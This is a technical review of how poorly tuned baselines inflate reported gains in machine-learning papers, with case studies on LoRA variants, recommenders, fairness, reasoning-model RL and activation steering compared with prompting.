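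At the start of training, PiSSA's largest eigenvalue, the measure of curvature, was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components of W, had about twice LoRA's curvature and a best rate 3.2 times lower. For two other variants, the curvature was up to 100 times higher but the best rate was only about 18 times lower, so curvature predicts the direction of the change in learning rate better than its size. The explanation also covers only variants that change the starting values. DoRA and LoFT can start from the same point as LoRA and diverge later, and Lee and colleagues did not measure curvature during training.

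A month earlier, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, after running more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks, including image classification. They found that the learning rate mattered far more than other hyperparameters, and that well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Their study covers more methods and kinds of task, while Lee and colleagues cover more model sizes and ranks. The agreement between the studies makes it less likely that either result comes from an unusual choice of tasks or variants.

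Some variants may still be useful. Lee and colleagues left the learning-rate schedule and some other settings fixed. They also mention LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, whose inventors swept the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%. Some variants may also be better at something other than accuracy, such as preserving what the model already knew.

### Retuning helps baselines more than new methods

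If authors tune their own methods well and their baselines badly, retuning both should mainly improve the baselines. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) tested this for image classifiers trained on small datasets, usually with about 50 images per class. It re-evaluated eight published methods and ordinary training with cross-entropy loss. Each got 100 or 250 tuning trials per dataset, depending on its size, and a search algorithm stopped unpromising trials early.

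For three of the methods, the original experiments were similar enough to compare old and new accuracies directly. These are the approximate differences in percentage points:

| Method | Change in baseline | Change in method | Published lead | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks (2017) | +12 | −0.5 | +8 | −4 |
| Harmonic networks (2019) | +6 | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Full convolution (2020) | +18 | +5 | +5 | −8 |

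After retuning, all three baselines beat the method. Two improved by more than the method's original lead, and the third by about as much. Brigato and colleagues conclude that researchers had tuned their own methods to near their best but trained the baselines with defaults that suit large datasets. On a 1% sample of a standard image dataset, typical defaults gave about 46% accuracy, while the best settings, which used much stronger weight decay, gave about 58%.

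This comparison covers only three pairs, and the old and new experiments used different random samples of images. For two of the pairs, the new experiments also used a slightly harder test set, from which duplicates of training images had been removed. That probably explains the small losses for the first two methods, and the baselines' improvement may be even larger than it looks. The re-evaluation also had its own asymmetries. Brigato and colleagues chose the number of trials from preliminary experiments with the baseline, and gave no extra trials to methods with more hyperparameters. They also had to leave out one method's special loss functions because its paper described them too ambiguously.

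In *Everyone's a Winner!*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) showed that each of seven recent deep-learning models for recommending products or films could be presented as the best if they deliberately tuned it and left its rivals untuned. Beating untuned rivals is therefore almost no evidence that a recommender is better.

A small amount of tuning can be enough to beat a published baseline. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how physical systems such as fluids change over time. The Well is a large collection of simulations, published with baselines that had little or no tuning. Its creators described these baselines as examples, but later papers treated them as serious competitors. Pincha and colleagues tried tens of configurations per dataset under the original limit of 12 hours per run. They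 beat both published versions of the same type of network on 15 of 17 tasks, even though their model took one previous time step as input and the originals took up to four.

The improvement ranged from almost nothing on some three-dimensional astrophysics tasks to a more than 75-fold drop in error on one fluid task. That drop was so large partly because the baseline had failed to begin with, with an error above 10 on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. Pincha and colleagues also beat the best of all the published baselines, including convolutional networks, on ten tasks. They don't conclude from this result that their network is better, because they had not tuned the convolutional networks and would have been repeating the mistake they were criticising.

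### Fairness and privacy

Poorly tuned baselines can also distort research on responsible AI. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) examined the code behind Friedler and colleagues' widely used comparison of methods for making classifiers fairer. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness methods but left the ordinary classifiers underneath some of them at their default settings, and had chosen hyperparameters by test score. Their results varied a lot with how they split the data into training and test sets, which suggested that the fairness methods were unstable.

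Schelter and colleagues suspected that the untuned classifiers were responsible. They repeated this kind of experiment on a credit-risk dataset of 1,000 people, with two types of classifier, five fairness interventions and 16 random seeds. In many cases, tuning the classifier both raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they could not reproduce the original results directly and used only one small dataset for this test. In a separate experiment on firefighters' promotions, leaving the input features unscaled often pushed a logistic regression below 50% accuracy, worse than guessing, which would make any fairness method applied to it hard to judge.

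The evidence is more mixed for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. It caps each example's influence on a training step and then adds random noise, which lowers accuracy. Several studies have found that accuracy drops more for some groups than for others, but they usually reused hyperparameters from ordinary training. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues tuned the private models separately and suggested that this unequal harm need not occur.

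In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested on six datasets whether tuning private models separately reduces the accuracy gap between groups, and could not confirm it in general. With settings reused from non-private models, private training significantly widened the gap on four of the six. Separate tuning narrowed the gap on two of those four and eliminated the effect on only one. The result also depended on the measure used. On an employment dataset, tuning raised overall performance but improved none of the fairness measures. Tuning still made the results more predictable. Tuned private models with similar accuracy had similar gaps between groups, whereas settings reused from good non-private models sometimes gave much larger gaps.

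Demelius and colleagues also retested a variant of private training that was designed to reduce the unequal harm and had originally been evaluated with fixed hyperparameters. The variant had a smaller accuracy gap than standard private training on two of the six datasets both before and after tuning, but only one of those datasets was the same both times. An evaluation at fixed settings would therefore have been a poor guide to where the variant helps. Besides taking compute, tuning hyperparameters on private data can leak some information about the data.

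### What survived, and how representative the cases are

Some gains remained after equal tuning, though most were modest. Matrix optimizers still trained language models faster than AdamW. Harmonic networks, which build fixed filters into an image classifier, averaged 68.70% across Brigato and colleagues' six datasets, against 67.90% for the tuned baseline. They beat the baseline on four datasets and did worse on two, including the one in the table above. The other seven methods all averaged below the baseline, and the best of them was about three points lower.

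These cases cannot show what share of all published gains would shrink. Researchers are more likely to spend months on a re-evaluation when they suspect something is wrong, for example because a field reports large gains every year while practitioners keep using the old method. A re-evaluation that confirmed every original claim would also be harder to publish. The true share could be much lower than these studies suggest, and estimating it would require re-evaluating a random sample of papers.

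There is better evidence on how often authors tune at all. Of the LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues examined, 46 (72%) used a fixed learning rate. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific models, reproduces 20 baselines. Ten of them had fixed hyperparameters in their source papers, seven came from an explicit search, and three had been tuned on validation data in some other way. But a new method that beat an untuned baseline might also have beaten a tuned one. When *Automating ML for Science* restricted an agent to tuning hyperparameters, with the same time and hardware, the agent recovered only a small part of the improvement it made when it could also change the method.

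## Can published baseline results be trusted and reused?

Retuning every baseline takes more computation than most teams have, so they often copy a result from an earlier paper, run the method's original code, or write their own implementation instead.

Copying a baseline's published score takes no computation, and the method's inventors usually tuned it with care. But the score is useful only if it was measured under the same conditions as the new method's score. In 2021, Marie, Fujita and Rubino examined 769 papers on machine translation. They found that researchers increasingly copied scores from earlier work and claimed to have beaten them, without checking that the old and new scores were computed in the same way and on the same data. The most common score, BLEU, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference translation. It depends on how the software splits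 text into words, so two papers can report different scores for identical translations.

Developers of language models also copy scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all comparison scores from other reports. They reran the other models under one setup in only eight. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model, notes that the owner of the Multi-Challenge benchmark replaced its judge (the model that grades the answers) and 54 of its questions in February 2026.

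Running the original code avoids some of these problems, but that code is often incomplete, and its settings may suit only the original data. Writing a new implementation lets a team run every method in the same software, but papers leave out details that matter. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues found that public implementations of the same reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, could reach very different scores on the same simulated robot tasks.

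### Old recommenders on MovieLens

Recommender systems, which predict what a person will like, provide the best-documented case of bad baseline numbers. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, re-examined five years of results on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a random 10% of the ratings, predict them, and report the root-mean-square error:

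RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

The standard baseline is matrix factorization. It learns a vector for each user and each film and predicts a rating from the product of the two. A Bayesian version averages over many plausible sets of vectors.

Papers at leading conferences had reported steady progress over this baseline, but two of the old numbers looked odd. Results for essentially the same method, under two names, were 0.8256 and 0.803. And the Bayesian version was among the worst methods, although it had been the best way to train such a model in the Netflix Prize, an earlier contest on film ratings. Rendle and colleagues reran both:

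| Method | Published RMSE | RMSE when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| Best newer method (MRMA, 2017) | 0.7634 | not rerun |

The Bayesian baseline therefore tied with the best newer method and beat all the others. When Rendle and colleagues added information about dates and viewing histories, using ideas about a decade old, the error fell to 0.7485. This improved on MRMA by 0.0149, almost as much as the newer methods had gained between 2013 and 2017. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the viewing histories included which films a user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Removing that information made the results slightly worse, but the figures in the table aren't affected by this problem. Rendle and colleagues also acknowledge that the newer methods might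 improve with better tuning.

They needed only a small search. For gradient descent, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and regularization, within ranges that had worked in the Netflix Prize, and then increased the length of the vectors. Their main advantage was knowing which ranges to search, which a count of trials would not have shown.

The earlier papers had followed the usual advice by using public data, searching over hyperparameters and often reporting standard deviations. One gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, yet the rerun improved the baseline's score by 0.056, more than a hundred times as much. The standard deviation measured only how much the result varied within one poor setup. Rendle and colleagues also point out that rerunning the code may reproduce the published number, but that is no evidence that the method was set up well. An expert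 may centre the ratings, shuffle the data or stop training early without thinking these steps worth reporting, and someone else's search may never include them.

The Netflix Prize rewarded low error however contestants achieved it, so they kept improving plain matrix factorization. Its published error fell from 0.94 to about 0.90, though a small part of the drop came from a change of test set. Researchers working on MovieLens had little reason to improve an old method, since such results are hard to publish. Rendle and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers compare new methods with existing results on shared benchmarks, where many people have already tuned the old methods, instead of running as many baselines as possible themselves.

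### When several groups repeat the same poor result

A baseline result can be misleading even when several research groups agree on it. Several groups, including one studying reproducibility, had found that an older recommender called iALS performed poorly. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported much better results for iALS with the same data splits and metrics.

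iALS is matrix factorization for data on what people watched or bought. It minimises

Σ_watched (ŷ − 1)² + α₀ Σ_all ŷ² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

where ŷ is the predicted score for a user and an item, and W and H contain the user and item vectors. The first term pushes the scores of watched items towards 1, the second pushes all scores towards 0, and the third keeps the vectors small. If α₀ is zero, the model can simply predict 1 for everything, and if α₀ is huge, it predicts 0. The best λ also depends on α₀ and on the length of the vectors, so a search that varies one setting at a time or uses only short vectors can easily miss the good region.

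Rendle and colleagues tuned by hand. They plotted the three terms separately to see when one dominated, searched roughly with medium-length vectors, and then kept doubling the length and refining the other settings until the results stopped improving. On a film dataset, Recall@20 (roughly the share of a user's held-out items that appear among the top 20 recommendations) rose from the 0.360 and 0.363 that earlier groups had reported to 0.395, level with a well-known neural method. On a song dataset, it rose from 0.211 to 0.309, and only one of the other published methods did better.

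The earlier groups had used automated searches. The final vectors were very long, with 2,048 numbers for films and 8,192 for songs. With the tuned settings, vectors of 64 and 256 numbers already beat the old results, although longer vectors improved the scores considerably. The study is weaker evidence that people tune better than software given the same number of trials, because trials are hard to count when someone is also studying plots and drawing on years of experience.

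### Neural recommenders against simple methods

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (*Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, 2019) tried to reproduce 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and succeeded with seven, after asking authors for any missing code and data. They then gave each simple baseline 35 tuning trials and generally kept the neural methods' published settings, since the data and code were the same. Simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already likes, often beat six of the seven. The exception, Mult-VAE, beat the simplest baselines by 10% to 20% but beat a tuned linear model only slightly, and not on every measure. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, 2019) extended the work and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural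 recommenders.

The published code and data also contained errors that an exact rerun would have repeated. The SpectralCF method had 50% higher recall than the best simple baseline on the MovieLens split that its inventors released. But popular films were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. With new random splits, SpectralCF's recall was 0.184, compared with 0.185 for recommending the most popular films to everyone and 0.291 for the best simple baseline. In two other projects, the code set the number of training passes based on test scores.

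Copied hyperparameters were also a problem. The MCRec paper compared its method with a neural baseline, NeuMF, using hyperparameters from the original NeuMF paper that had been chosen for different data. Many later papers used NeuMF as their baseline, although it lost to simple methods on one of two datasets and to a linear model on the other.

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2022), in *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, tuned ten recommenders under identical conditions on three common datasets. Neither of the two neural models came first on any accuracy measure. The researchers published the tuned models so that others could reuse them, but warned that larger datasets might give different results.

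### Reasoning models

Many recent papers use reinforcement learning to make language models better at solving math problems. The usual baseline is the same model before this training. Measuring it requires no training, but its score still depends on how it is evaluated.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many such models in one software setup, choosing the sampling settings separately for each model. The developers of Open-RS, a set of three small models, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks. In the retest on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition, the starting model scored 28.7% and the three trained models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The standard deviation between runs was about five points or more, so these differences could easily be luck. Among the models trained from that starting point,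 only DeepScaleR improved significantly across benchmarks, reaching 37.0% on AIME 2024. Training gave clearer gains when the starting model had not already learned to reason step by step, but the original developer's own instruction tuning usually gave larger ones.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much the evaluation itself could change a score:

- Sampling: the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and another sampling setting changed it by up to 8.
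- Prompt format: models trained to follow instructions did worse without the template they had learned to expect.
- Length limit: a low limit cut off long answers before the model reached a result.
- Software: two evaluation programs, which can differ in how they write prompts and extract answers, gave one model 26.6% both times but another 22.2% and 17.7%.
- Hardware: the same model's score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters.

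Later in 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and argued that most had under-reported their starting models' scores. One of these, *Spurious Rewards*, found that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500. It reported a score of about 49% for the starting model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other groups also got about 64%. Against that baseline, the improvement would be only about six points. Chandak and colleagues suspect that training mostly taught the models to handle the evaluation's format, and that better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have done the same without training.

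Chandak and colleagues' comparison has its own weakness, because the scores before and after training come from different setups. A setup that adds 15 points to the starting model's score might also add some to the trained model's. Running both models in the same setup would test this, and they ask researchers to release their trained models and individual answers so that others can do so. Until someone runs that test, their analysis is good evidence that the published gains are unreliable, but not that the gains are absent.

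Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, ran 20 trained models alongside their starting models. On problems where the trained models had done better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80% on the same problems. They had often been able to solve the problems but had run out of tokens. Some improvement remained in the 16 cases where the starting model nearly always finished within the limit used in training. In those cases, the trained model's finished answers to physics problems were correct more often.

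A software error can weaken baselines in several papers at once. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that combine fine-tuning on worked solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage. The baseline does the fine-tuning first and the reinforcement learning second. When a batch of training examples does not fit in memory, the software splits it and adds up the gradients from the parts. A bug in a widely used library discarded all but the first part. Fixing it raised the average score of ordinary fine-tuning from 48.3 to 53.4, and also fixing a smaller bug raised it to 54.0. Fine-tuning with separate software that did not have the first bug gave 53.8, which supports the correction.

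Researchers had trained the new methods in that other software, so the bug affected only the baselines. The team that proposed the Prefix-RFT method had copied its baseline results from an affected paper. Another team had used a learning rate ten times lower for fine-tuning, which lowered the baseline's score about as much as the bugs did. With these problems fixed, the two-stage baseline averaged 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best published result among five newer methods.

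That 53.2 was itself copied. Limozin and colleagues reimplemented only two of the newer methods and ran each once. One of them, LUFFY, scored 46.3 instead of the published 50.1. If they had reported only their own run, the baseline's lead over LUFFY would have looked almost four points larger. They reported both numbers, so readers could see that the baseline beat LUFFY on either one.

### When a copied number is usable

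A team can reasonably reuse a published baseline result if it passes five tests:

- Same data: the benchmark version and the split into training and test data must match. The developer's own report gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B 55.4%, but on the full MATH test set, so the number is not comparable with scores on MATH-500. *Rufus-Air* leaves out any number that does not name its benchmark version, even if the model's developer published it.
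- Same metric code: this includes the prompt template, the length limit, the sampling settings and the program or judge that marks the answers.
- Same model version: a model's name can cover several variants. *Rufus-Air* warns that some of its copied scores belong to reasoning variants, and that the versions without reasoning score far lower.
- Comparable tuning: the source should state how its authors chose the baseline's settings, and they should have chosen them for this dataset. If it is silent, the safest assumption is that nobody tuned the baseline.
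- A successful reproduction: the team should be able to obtain at least one published figure from the same source in its own setup.

The last test is informative only with enough runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, as the small starting model's did on AIME 2024, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8, so a match within five points would mean little. Averaging ten runs on each side reduces that standard deviation to 2.1. Even a close match does not replace the test of tuning, because several groups reproduced the poor iALS results.

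If a number fails any of these tests, the team should rerun the baseline or clearly mark the result as copied. *Rufus-Air* puts its copied scores in grey columns and lists the source of each. Such labels matter most when a table mixes copied and retuned results, as in some activation steering research. Shared implementations, like those from Dorna and colleagues for unlearning, make baselines easier to rerun.

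## Does activation steering beat prompting when both are tuned?

Activation steering and prompting both change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so people who propose a steering method usually need to show that it beats prompting. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting clearly beat steering, even though steering received more tuning. Later studies closed much of the gap by training and tuning the steering vectors better, and some newer methods now score higher than prompting. But those studies tuned their prompts little or not at all, so steering's wins are less certain than prompting's win on AxBench.

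### What each side can tune

To steer a model, researchers choose a layer, the tokens to steer, a coefficient and a method for computing the vector. The vector can come from a difference of average activations, a probe's direction, or gradient descent. For a prompt, they choose the wording, any examples, and whether to place it before the user's message, after it, or in a system prompt (a standing instruction for the whole conversation). They can also write several drafts and keep the best. Researchers often search over the steering choices but write the prompt only once.

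Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, describe a coarse-to-fine search that would suit both steering and prompting. They steered two small models towards 36 writing styles, such as formal, sarcastic or rhyming. For each style, they first tried two layers with coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They tested each of the ten settings on five questions, and a language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for style and for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, they kept the one with the strongest style. They then tried coefficients within 0.5 of that setting's coefficient at the same layer, in steps of 0.1. They stopped early if any setting reached 90 for style with enough coherence.

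This search covers at most 20 settings and 100 rated answers per style. The study has no prompting baseline, but a prompt search of the same size would be simple. A team could write ten prompts that differ in wording and placement, test them on the same five questions, and keep the best one that meets the same coherence limit. It could then test ten edits of that prompt, such as adding examples or making the instruction more forceful. The best prompt and the best steering setting would then both need a final test on new questions.

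Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials would still not equalize computation. Subbiah and colleagues generated about 5,000 responses per style to compute each steering vector before tuning it, a step that prompting doesn't require.

The search also has to use the task the vectors will be used for. Many of their vectors, which they tuned on short questions, became much weaker when the models had to write summaries or emails. Second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, though the tweet style became stronger. When they applied two vectors at once, the average style score fell by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and how they combined the vectors. A user who wants several styles may therefore need a new search for each combination.

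### How AxBench compared them

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to test steering on a wide range of concepts and to compare it with prompting and fine-tuning. The steering test works as follows:

1. They chose four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. These layers already had published sparse autoencoders with descriptions of their features.
2. For each site, they sampled 500 of those descriptions as concepts, such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".
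3. For each concept, they had GPT-4o-mini write 72 responses that contain it. They added 72 ordinary responses from the model they planned to steer.
4. They used this data to build a vector or to fine-tune the model.
5. They gave the steered model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated up to 128 tokens for each instruction at each of 14 strengths.
6. GPT-4o-mini rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f).
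7. They picked the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. In one example, the concept was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The prompted model got 1 for the concept and 2 for the other ratings, so its overall score was 1.5. ReFT-r1, a steering method introduced with the benchmark, left the concept out at a strength of 0.2. At 1.0 it got 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and at 1.2 it wrote about picnics and laughter and ignored the question. A small error in the strength can therefore make a working vector look useless.

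For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt per concept, with examples if it chose to include them. The researchers put this prompt before the instruction and did not compare it with other drafts. These are the average scores over the four sites:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction before the user's message | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A small trained edit to the activations at four layers | 0.741 |
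| ReFT-r1 | One vector, trained both to detect the concept and to add it | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.239 |
| SAE | The direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Supervised steering vector | One vector, trained to make the responses with the concept more likely | 0.026 |

Prompting beat steering with only one attempt per concept, compared with 14 for steering, which makes the result more convincing. Drafting more prompts and choosing sensibly among them would only have helped prompting.

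Prompting had some advantages that the count of attempts leaves out. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the prompts, is a stronger writer than the small models that followed them. It was also told to write prompts that made them mention the concept even where it seemed out of place, which is close to what earns a high concept rating.

The search for steering settings also had gaps. The researchers didn't search over layers for the single-vector methods, although the layer mattered. On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. For the trained vectors, they chose training settings such as the learning rate by how well each vector detected its concept, because they lacked the compute to measure steering for every setting. Detection is a poor guide to steering, since linear probes detected concepts as well as ReFT-r1 but averaged only 0.098 when used for steering.

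AxBench therefore gives good evidence that a plain prompt beats these vectors as the researchers trained them. It gives weaker evidence about the best a trained vector can do, especially the supervised steering vector. That vector scored 0.026, while unsteered models scored about 0.16 on AxBench's concepts in a later study with a different judge. Because a small enough steering strength leaves the model almost unsteered, the lower score suggests a problem with the vector's training or its range of strengths.

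### What retuning did for the trained vector

A few months later, a group with several of the same members returned to this method. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed a new training objective, reference-free preference steering (RePS). They compared it with AxBench's language-modelling objective, which simply makes responses with the concept more likely.

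RePS trains on pairs of responses to the same instruction x, where y_c contains the concept and y does not. While the vector is active, training tries to increase

Δ⁺ = (β/|y_c|) · log p(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) · log p(y | x)

where |y| is the length of a response and p is the steered model's probability. The weight β is larger when the unsteered model finds y_c much less likely than y, as it usually does when the concept has nothing to do with the instruction. A matching term, Δ⁻, rewards the opposite preference while the model runs with any positive component along the vector removed from its activations. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the logistic function. One vector can therefore learn both to add a concept and to suppress it.

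The researchers gave every combination of objective and method the same 72 tuning runs. These covered three layers with 24 settings each: two batch sizes, two learning rates, three training lengths and two dropout rates. They picked the best settings by steering score on three development concepts and then trained at AxBench's four sites. They applied the same procedure to LoRA and LoReFT:

| Method | AxBench | Retuned, same objective | Retuned, RePS |
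|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.026 | 0.650 | 0.720 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.640 | 0.714 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.751 | 0.770 |

Retuning moved the steering vector trained with the old objective from last place to ahead of every steering vector in AxBench, with a score of 0.650. RePS scored 0.070 higher than this retuned baseline. Measured against AxBench's old figure, the improvement would have been 0.694, about ten times as large, but nearly all of it would have come from changes that also help the old objective.

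Several things changed besides the number of tuning runs:

- Learning rate: AxBench tried values from 0.001 to 0.02 and chose 0.01. The RePS study tried 0.04 and 0.08, which are both outside that range.
- Choice of settings: the RePS study selected them by steering score, and AxBench by concept detection.
- Coefficients in training: AxBench trained the vector at one fixed strength and rescaled it afterwards. In the RePS study, training used coefficients drawn at random from 2 to 20, so the vector had to work over a range of strengths. Without this, scores varied much more from one tuning run to the next.
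- Scaling at test time: AxBench multiplied each strength by the concept's largest activation, while the RePS study used the coefficients directly.

The scaling may matter more than it seems. AxBench computes a concept's activation as the product of the model's activation and the vector w, then multiplies w by the largest such activation before adding it to the model. Doubling the length of w doubles both factors, so the addition becomes four times as large. AxBench avoided this problem for most methods by fixing the vector's length at one, but it made an exception for the supervised steering vector, which steered badly under that constraint. The RePS study also left the length free, so removing the constraint cannot explain the improvement, but the length could have pushed AxBench's 14 strengths outside the useful range.

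No experiment tests these changes separately, so the rise from 0.026 to 0.650 can only be attributed to all of them together. LoRA and LoReFT gained only 0.025 and 0.010, even though the researchers also tuned their strength, which AxBench had not done. These small gains suggest that the original vector had a specific problem, rather than that every method in AxBench was badly tuned.

The comparison between RePS and the retuned baseline is fairer, but Wu and colleagues still gave RePS some help. They trained vectors with RePS on ten random concepts and kept the three concepts whose scores best tracked the average. They also used the small development set to choose among several versions of RePS, tuning that the older objective didn't get. They tried only two learning rates, so every choice was at an edge of the search space. On Gemma-2-9B, all the steering vectors did best at the higher rate,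 so an even higher one might have been better.

RePS probably helps a little. It beat the language-modelling objective in 11 of 12 comparisons on the Gemma-2 models. On the larger Gemma-3 models, where each method got 168 runs, its advantage for steering vectors was only 0.011 with 12 billion parameters and 0.041 with 27 billion. The researchers suggest that the more extensive search may have narrowed the gap by improving all the methods.

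Their results table also mixes old and new numbers. They state that they copied the LoReFT, ReFT-r1, difference-in-means and SAE rows from AxBench. The Gemma-2 prompting scores match AxBench's to the third decimal place, so they almost certainly come from there too, with prompts that nobody had retuned.

Prompting's average of 0.894 was still above the best retuned average of 0.770. The exception was the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, on which LoRA trained with RePS scored about 0.80 at both sites, while prompting scored 0.70 and 0.73. Prompting improved quickly with model size, reaching about 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B, 1.49 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.55 on Gemma-3-27B. The RePS vectors scored 1.23 and 1.27 on the two Gemma-3 models. For those models, the researchers had raised the limit on response length from 128 to 768 tokens because prompting did best at that length. This tuned the baseline slightly,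 and it suggests that the shorter limit had lowered prompting's scores in the earlier results.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

A prompt also changes activations, and researchers can measure how. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The differences were large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences, and almost zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, so they let the strength depend on the activation h at each token:

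h ← h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, w and b are trained parameters that set the strength at each token, and α is an overall coefficient. The most successful version on AxBench applied this steering at every layer and was trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused.

On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, this version scored 0.871 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 for Gemma-2-9B. The prompting scores, copied from AxBench, were 0.731 and 1.075. The lead on the larger model is only 0.045, and this version was the best of several, so a second draft of each prompt might have reversed it. The lead is clearer on the smaller model, but the steered answers there were noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

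Most of the improvement on the larger model came without varying the strength. A single constant vector, trained to imitate the prompt's activations, scored 0.903. Constant vectors at every layer scored 1.053, and making the strength depend on the token added the last 0.067. In the personality tests, steering the question as well as the response made little difference, so that choice may need less tuning than the choice of layers.

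The personality tests covered evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour. The researchers used two other traits, apathy and humour, to choose hyperparameters. They then adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones and compared how strongly each expressed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
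| Imitation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer steering only matched prompting on the Llama models but beat it by 12 points on Qwen. The prompts came from an existing automated pipeline that writes five instructions for each trait, and the researchers did not search for better ones. They also used judges to discard training responses that lacked the trait or were incoherent, so the new method learned only from successful prompts. A prompting baseline could use the same judges to choose among several drafts.

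Prompting did better than steering at following exact rules about format, such as writing a certain number of sections. The all-layer method that had worked best on AxBench lost to prompting on all four models. A version trained on the output text instead of the activations followed 71.9% of instructions on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 85.7% for prompting. It was about level with prompting on two other models and slightly behind on the fourth. This is partly because one vector for "write several sections" can't specify how many. With such instructions left out, this version beat prompting on three of the four models.

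Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. When Heyman and Vandeputte kept the instruction in the prompt and also steered at one layer, accuracy rose by 7 to 24 points over prompting alone, with some loss of coherence. They did not test whether repeating or rewording the instruction would have produced some of the same gain.

### Fixed and tuned settings in a newer method

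A difference in means can pick up more than the intended concept. If most of the examples with the concept are about cooking, the vector will also push the model towards cooking. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove such side effects by comparing the target concept with many others. They compute a matrix

A = S_target − r · (average S of the other concepts)

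where S measures how a concept's activations spread around the average of all the concepts, and r sets how strongly to penalise directions that the others share. They keep the k directions in which A is largest and discard the rest of the difference in means. No gradient training is necessary, but the method adds two hyperparameters, k and r, to the usual strength.

In a test on ten AxBench concepts, taking about 90% of the examples from one group of topics cut the score of an unfiltered vector from 0.565 to 0.306, while the new method still scored 0.543. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as the coefficient.

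In the main experiments, they tuned every steering method separately for each concept and also tested their own with k fixed at 32 and r at 1. They searched over the strength in both cases. The following scores are for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench uses its usual scale from 0 to 2, and the others run from 0 to 100:

| Method | AxBench | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
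| Prompting | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Best older steering method | 0.53 | 85.7 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
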